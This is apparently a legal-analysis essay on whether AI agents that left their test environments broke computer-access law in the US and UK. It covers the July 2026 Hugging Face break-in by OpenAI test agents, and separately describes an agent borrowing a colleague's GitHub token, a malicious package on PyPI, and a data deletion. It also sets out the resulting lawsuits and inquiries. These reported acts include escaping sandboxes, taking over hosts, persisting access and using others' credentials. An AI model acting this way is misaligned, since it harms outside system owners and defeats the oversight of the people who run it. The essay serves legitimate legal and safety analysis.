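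The management interface looks more like a break-in, because the agent gained control of a host it had not been assigned to attack. But the interface didn't ask for a password, so under an authentication test the agent bypassed no barrier. *Morris* doesn't fit neatly either, because the agent used the interface for its intended function, listing and starting containers. The problem was that this agent used it, and did so to avoid the exercise.

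An offence is even more doubtful because OpenAI owned the host, chose to run the agent there and gave it hacking tools. A company can hardly break into its own computer, even if its agent does something there that the company would not have allowed. The same is true of Palisade. Both cases resemble unauthorized access in form and are useful evidence of what an agent might do on somebody else's machine, but neither has an outside victim.

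In July 2026, agents did enter somebody else's machine in a similar way. The application they took over on a Modal customer's rented machine had no password either. A British court would have little trouble finding that the customer hadn't consented. In the United States, the defence could point to the missing password, but that argument may be weak. *hiQ* was about reading pages that LinkedIn had chosen to publish. The agents exploited the application to control its container, so the case is closer to *Morris* unless the customer had meant to offer that control to strangers.

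Using the stranger's token comes much closer to the offence than what happened in the chess or container case. Hugging Face had tied the account to its holder, who had given the agent no permission, and the agent used the token to act as that person. The holder had published the token by mistake, which made the account easier to get into but did not open it to everyone.

The main doubt is whether the search returned any private data. If the agent saw only Hugging Face's public datasets, which anyone may read, an American court might conclude that it obtained nothing restricted. A British prosecutor could argue that making the server carry out a search as the account holder was unauthorized use of a program, whatever the search found, but a search that any visitor could have run is a weak basis for a charge.

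The July break-in at Hugging Face fits the conduct part of (a)(2) best. Agents used the automatic processing of uploaded datasets to run commands on the company's machines. Morris similarly exploited the mail service, and in both cases strangers were allowed to use the service but not to control the computer behind it. Agents also obtained private information, as (a)(2) requires. The limits they overcame were technical, so the footnote in *Van Buren* about contracts and policies makes no difference.

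Permission could still vary between acts in the same incident. Some dataset owners approved the agents' requests for access. Opening those datasets to cheat was probably still authorized under the gate test, because Van Buren's improper purpose didn't make his access unauthorized. If an agent lied to get the approval, the consent would be easier to challenge.

### Damage, failed attempts and false names

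It is less certain that the break-in caused "damage" under (a)(5). Copying a file leaves it intact, and the U.S. Supreme Court described damage and loss as technological harms, such as corrupted files. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. However, one agent changed a private code repository, and agents set up a way to keep sending commands to the company's machines. A prosecutor could argue that both acts impaired the integrity of Hugging Face's systems. The cost of investigating and repairing a break-in counts as "loss", but (a)(5)(C) requires both damage and loss.

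The PocketOS case, by contrast, shows that severe harm doesn't settle whether access was unauthorized. The deletion made the company's data unavailable, but both the data and the token belonged to PocketOS. Subsections (a)(5)(B) and (C) cover access without authorization but not access that exceeds authorization, so they would apply only if the agent, which was already working for the company, had no authorization at all to access the hosting account. Subsection (a)(5)(A) requires damage that nobody authorized, but it doesn't require access.

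Subsection (a)(5)(A) also fits attacks that work through other people's downloads. When Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, it had not yet entered any victim's computer, and the Council of Europe's explanation of the Budapest Convention suggests that sending a file is not access. The agent then used credentials obtained through the package to enter a security company's database, which was access in the ordinary sense, and it had no permission to do so.

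British and American law also treat failed attempts differently. OpenAI's long-running model tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. If those machines had belonged to strangers, the conduct for the British section 1 offence would have been complete as soon as the agent made a computer send the login request. In the United States, this could only be an attempt under (a)(2), because the agent obtained no information.

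British law also deals more directly with acting under someone else's name. The Crown Prosecution Service cites a case in which the court held that data becomes less reliable when a computer records the wrong person as its source. Impairing the reliability of data falls under section 3. Claude Opus 4.6's use of a colleague's GitHub token could therefore fall under that section, even if the agent's user was entitled to see all the code involved. A US prosecutor would have to argue that a false name in the records impairs their integrity, which is possible but less obvious.

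British law applies only if a case has a significant link with the part of the UK concerned, for example because the accused or the target computer was there. The comparison is therefore partly hypothetical for American companies whose agents broke into American servers.

### Whether criminal categories suit software

Describing an agent's behavior in criminal terms can be misleading. Legislators wrote the CFAA long before modern AI, and Cohen and colleagues point out that its mental-state requirements suit human actors. Wu cites a principle of agency law, the law on acting for someone else, that programs are instruments of the people who use them and have no legal capacity. On this view, an agent can no more trespass than a crowbar can. Asking whether the agent trespassed may also draw attention away from the company that left a sandbox open or switched off a safeguard.

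This is a good reason not to call an agent a criminal, but an investigator can still establish whose system the agent entered and whether the owner had allowed it before deciding who is to blame. The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) also treats access and intent separately when it considers a security agent that enters an outside system without its developer or operator expecting it to. It concludes that the CFAA may prohibit the access, although criminal intent would be much harder to prove.

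Whether access was authorized can't be completely separated from who is responsible for it, because authorization always belongs to a particular person or organization. Wu explains, in discussing Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, that if a user may enter a website but the company providing the user's agent may not, a court has to decide whose access it is judging. This hardly matters in the Hugging Face case, because neither OpenAI nor anyone working on the test had permission to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. The access was therefore unauthorized whoever the law treats as responsible.

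The answer is less clear for the GitHub token at Anthropic. The user who wanted the pull request could probably have submitted it from their own account. If the law treats the access as the user's, using the borrowed token looks like a forbidden way to do something the user was entitled to do. There may have been no permission if the access is instead treated as the agent's or the developer's.

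## Knowledge, intent and who answers for the act

Even when the access was clearly unauthorized, as at Hugging Face, a conviction also requires someone with a guilty state of mind, and that person can be much harder to find. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face, and prosecutors can't charge the agents that recognized the attack was outside their task. Civil courts can order a company to pay or change its practices on less demanding grounds. All the known lawsuits over the break-in are civil.

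### What the accused must have intended or known

The required state of mind varies between offences, and within one offence it can differ for the access and for the damage.

| Offence | Access or act | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2) | The person intends the access | Not required |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A) | The person knowingly sends a program, code or command | The person intends it |
| CFAA (a)(5)(B) | The person intends the access | The person is reckless about it |
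| CFAA (a)(5)(C) | The person intends the access | Required, but no state of mind about it |
| UK section 1 | The person intends to secure access and knows it is unauthorized | Not required |
| UK section 3 | The person knows the act is unauthorized | The person intends impairment or is reckless about it |

Recklessness means going ahead despite being aware of a serious and unjustified risk. It appears only in the column for damage, so none of these offences covers a person who was merely reckless about whether a break-in would happen.

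The intent required for the British section 1 offence need not be aimed at any particular program, data or computer, so a person who sends an agent into whatever servers it can find can be guilty without knowing which ones it will enter. But the person must know that the access is unauthorized. The engineer in the invoicing example intends the agent to open the company's code, which is allowed. If the agent uses the manager's password to get into the payroll folder, the engineer neither intended that access nor knew about it.

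### An offence without an offender

These requirements lead to the awkward argument that nobody committed the offence, even though somebody's servers were broken into. The offence requires a person who intended the access. The agent may have written something that looks like intent, but it is not a legal person, and the developer did not intend the access.

The offence generally requires a person, but a company counts as one. American courts can convict a company for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work. The guilty person doesn't have to carry out each step. If a user tells an agent to break into a competitor's server, Alston & Bird expect courts to treat the agent as the user's tool and attribute the intent to the user.

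The claim that the agent itself can't be guilty also holds under current law. A prosecutor might instead treat the agent like an employee, so that whatever it knew counts as the company's knowledge. The agent's written statement that its user had authorized only the target server would then be damaging evidence against the company. This approach is partly reasonable, because the company chose to give an agent work that a person might otherwise have done. But it would make the company criminally liable even if every human there had been at most careless, and it would rely on written reasoning that may not reflect why the agent acted. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

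The claim that the developer did not intend the access is easier to attack. Alston & Bird distinguish a user who gives broad or vague instructions from one whose agent does something nobody could reasonably have anticipated. If the instructions were vague, a court might ask whether the break-in was foreseeable enough for the user to count as knowingly taking part. A company would find it harder to claim surprise if it had ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or granted excessive permissions.

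OpenAI's July test doesn't fit neatly into either group. The instructions were quite specific, but OpenAI had switched off the filters on dangerous hacking requests. Its staff had also found, days before the attack, that agents had made themselves administrators of the package server.

Cohen and colleagues argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet could be reckless enough for subsection (a)(5)(B). That may be a fair description of the risk, but the offence also requires the person to have accessed the computer intentionally. The precedents they cite don't resolve this problem, because both involved intentional access. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a civil case from 2021, Porsche meant to send a remote software update to the cars, although it didn't intend the damage the update caused. Morris meant his program to enter other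 people's computers, whereas OpenAI did not mean its agents to enter Hugging Face's. The recklessness theory also requires damage, which is uncertain in the OpenAI case.

Warnings could instead count toward knowledge under the doctrine of willful blindness. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a person is willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness isn't enough. The OpenAI staff who traced the agents' network scanning to ExploitGym in June and let the test continue made a bad decision, but they had looked into the alert rather than avoided it. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI erased the agents' messages to avoid reading them. Willful blindness also substitutes for knowledge, so it fits the British requirement of knowing that access is unauthorized better than the American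 requirement of intending the access.

It is harder to decide what a developer knew when it runs many agents. Suppose a company launches 10,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into an outside system. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one breaks in is about 99.995%. A company that knew these figures would be practically certain of a break-in somewhere, and the law often treats practical certainty about a result as knowledge. However, a builder who starts a very large project may be almost certain that a worker will be injured, and courts don't usually find that the builder knowingly injured that worker. The comparison with the builder is weaker if the company could have removed most of the risk cheaply.

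On the public evidence, the argument mostly succeeds for the July break-in, and OpenAI seems unlikely to be convicted of unauthorized access. The argument would be much weaker for a developer that reran the test without changing the sandbox.

US Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcement of the CFAA against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. But the law firm Alston & Bird points out that the order doesn't expand the CFAA, so prosecutors still have to prove intent as before.

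### Whose access it was in Amazon v. Perplexity

A court has to decide whether a company accessed a computer before it asks what the company intended. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered the question of access in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on August 4, 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls it the first ruling on whether an agent that helps a user navigate a website makes unauthorized access under the CFAA.

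Customers used the Assistant, an agent in Perplexity's Comet web browser, to shop for them in their own password-protected Amazon accounts. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself and that its use broke Amazon's terms of service. In March, a district court barred the Assistant from the site because it thought Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'. The appeals court lifted that order.

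Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the court defined access as "entering a computer system itself" and read the word "whoever" in the CFAA as referring to a person, not a software tool. The Assistant sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which returned instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court therefore concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with the agent's help. It distinguished *Power Ventures* on this basis, because the company's own systems in that case had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

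The ruling was an assessment of Amazon's chances, not a final judgment. It covered only the CFAA and California's computer-access law, so Amazon could still sue on other grounds, such as breach of its terms. The court also said the result might be different if an AI company controlled its agent more closely, if the agent had more autonomy, or if the company's servers contacted the website directly.

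On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of the court, according to Yona of the legal site FindLaw. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association supported the request. The association said the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator answers for what the agent does, and that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on September 10 and left the August ruling in place. The case has gone back to the district court.

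### When nobody asked for the access

In the July test, OpenAI was both the developer and the user. Its staff set the task, its servers ran the models, and the agents did not reach Hugging Face through a customer's computer. They also worked for days without supervision. The facts that helped Perplexity are therefore absent, so if any person or company accessed Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI is the obvious candidate.

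But Amazon's customers had asked the Assistant to go to Amazon, and nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to go to Hugging Face. The ruling is better read as helping to identify whose access it was, while leaving open whether that person intended it. It could also be read to mean that no person has accessed anything when software goes somewhere its user never sent it, but then a developer would perversely face less risk from an agent that ignored its instructions than from one that followed them. The court's remark that more autonomy could lead to liability suggests it would not accept that result.

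Under the ruling, when Claude Opus 4.6 used a colleague's GitHub token to open a pull request, the access would probably count as the user's, because the user had sent the agent to GitHub. But the user had not asked it to borrow a token and presumably expected it to use the user's own login. The intent requirement would protect the user from a conviction for what the agent did on its own initiative. It would protect them less if they saw which token the agent was using and told it to continue.

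### Claims for compensation

The CFAA allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation to sue. According to Cooley's summary, a claimant must show, among other things, a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and investigating a large intrusion could easily cost that much. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could base such claims on recklessness or foreseeability. The lower standard of proof in civil cases would help them, but they must still prove a violation, so they would face the same difficulty in showing that the access was intentional. The subsection that allows these suits also rules out claims for the negligent design of software, and OpenAI would probably cite it against anyone who argued that the company had designed its agent carelessly.

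Ordinary negligence doesn't require intent. The victim has to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a loss. Whether the company could have foreseen the harm is central. Since the July break-in and the disclosures by Anthropic and AISI, developers who test agents' hacking skills can no longer argue, as they might have in early 2026, that no agent has ever left a test to attack a third party.

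A claim over the July attack itself depends on what OpenAI knew before July 11. By then, it knew that agents had got onto the internet and taken over its package server. This knowledge arguably made some harm to outsiders foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the exact route through a dataset processor.

A company in Hugging Face's position faces two other obstacles. Courts often refuse compensation for negligence when the loss is purely financial, and the cost of investigating an intrusion may count as that kind of loss. OpenAI could also argue that flaws in Hugging Face's software contributed to the loss. That might reduce the compensation, but it is a poor excuse for the attack, because a software flaw doesn't give anyone permission to break in.

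Since the start of 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from answering a claim that it harmed someone by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. OpenAI could therefore still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, but not that it should be excused simply because the agents acted independently. AB 316 also doesn't create a new duty, so the victim still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Alston & Bird note that the law has no effect on federal criminal liability.

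### The suits against OpenAI

Hugging Face had taken no legal action against OpenAI by the end of September, according to Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face*. The first suit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit whose own computers had not been accessed, which sued OpenAI in San Francisco in late September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the suit's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

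LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It says OpenAI acted unlawfully by violating the state's computer-access law, and unfairly by making others bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST also alleges OpenAI disabled its safety classifiers on purpose and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. LASST wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and to change how the company develops its models. It isn't asking for damages.

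A private claimant under this law must have lost money or property. According to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*, LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work so that it could educate regulators and the public about the break-in. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer on similar grounds, because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. LASST will have to show that it did this work for its existing mission and not to prepare the lawsuit. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

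California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't need to show a loss of that kind. He sued OpenAI on November 16 under the same law and also accused it of creating a public nuisance, which in California means harm affecting a community or a considerable number of people. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing outsiders' resources.

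The difference between ignoring a warning and missing it would be crucial in a criminal trial, because ignoring it may be reckless, while missing it is at worst negligent. The difference matters less here, because the state can argue that the testing was unfair or a nuisance without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in. But if either suit depends on a violation of the computer-access law, the court will have to consider whether OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused its agents to do so.

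The state also alleges deception. Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety and security misled people, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This claim could succeed even if the attack was unforeseeable, because it concerns what OpenAI told the public about its precautions.

Bonta's office describes the attack as one of at least 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI told the state's investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, of which it had publicly reported 27. The figure counts losses of control, which were not all successful attacks. For foreseeability, the dates matter more than the total, because an incident that happened or was discovered after July 11 can't show what OpenAI knew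 before then. The complaint says OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. That would be strong evidence if OpenAI knew about it in June, but much weaker if it found out while reviewing old records.

The state is asking for court-ordered changes, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named OpenAI companies would together owe $400,000. The court could count violations very differently, such as by the number of misleading statements, but an order changing how OpenAI tests its models might well cost the company more than the penalties.

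CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI responded by saying the suit appeared to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's disclosures show that other developers' agents did break into outside systems. But if the problem is common, OpenAI will find it harder to say that nobody could have expected it. OpenAI has also called the attack a "warning shot", which implies that the danger became clear in July, while the state's case depends on earlier warnings. No court had ruled on the state's claims when Bonta filed them.

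### Official inquiries

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement in July, but no criminal charge has become public. Inquiries since then have mostly been about how AI companies test and supervise their models.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. At the end of that month, Reuters reported that an official of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, had confirmed an industry-wide probe that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios added that the probe had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

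Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and that his office then issued a subpoena. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, he said that month that his office was also examining Anthropic. Other states have demanded information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. But OpenAI had kept its research model for internal use, so the complaint should be about containment and supervision rather than a product launch.

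### Legal duties for the agent itself

All these suits and inquiries seek to hold a human or a company responsible. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue that the law should also impose duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons or giving them rights. They say developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when a user orders them to. They are especially worried about "AI henchmen", loyal agents that would commit crimes for their users.

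If an agent could have a legal duty to stay out of other people's computers, a court or regulator could conclude that the agent had violated it without first identifying an employee who wanted the break-in. That would remove one step of the argument that nobody committed the offence. The agent's recorded reasoning would then be evidence about its own conduct, although a court would still need a way to decide what counts as intent in a model.

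The main objection to placing a legal duty on an agent is that the duty has little force if nobody can punish the agent for breaching it. An agent has no money to pay in damages and no liberty to lose, and there is no good reason to think the prospect of deactivation would deter it as prison deters a person. The developer would bear the real burden, so the law might as well impose the duty on the developer. Blaming the agent could even help the developer avoid blame, which AB 316 is meant to prevent.

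This objection does not defeat the proposal if the agent's duty is treated as a design standard and the company remains liable. A regulator could then require evidence that an agent reliably refuses to access computers illegally before a company gives it hacking tools or an internet connection. The standard would also cover agents whose users want them to commit the crime, where the user's instructions would be no safeguard.

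Computer-access law is too unsettled to give an agent clear guidance, particularly in the United States when only a written rule limits access. An agent that avoided everything possibly illegal would refuse a lot of legitimate work, while one that avoided only what was clearly illegal might take over a stranger's application because the application had no password. Developers would need a simpler rule, such as staying out of a stranger's system unless the owner has clearly allowed access. Many of the agents at Hugging Face already knew that they were outside their task, so training them to act on that knowledge would matter more than telling them about a legal duty.
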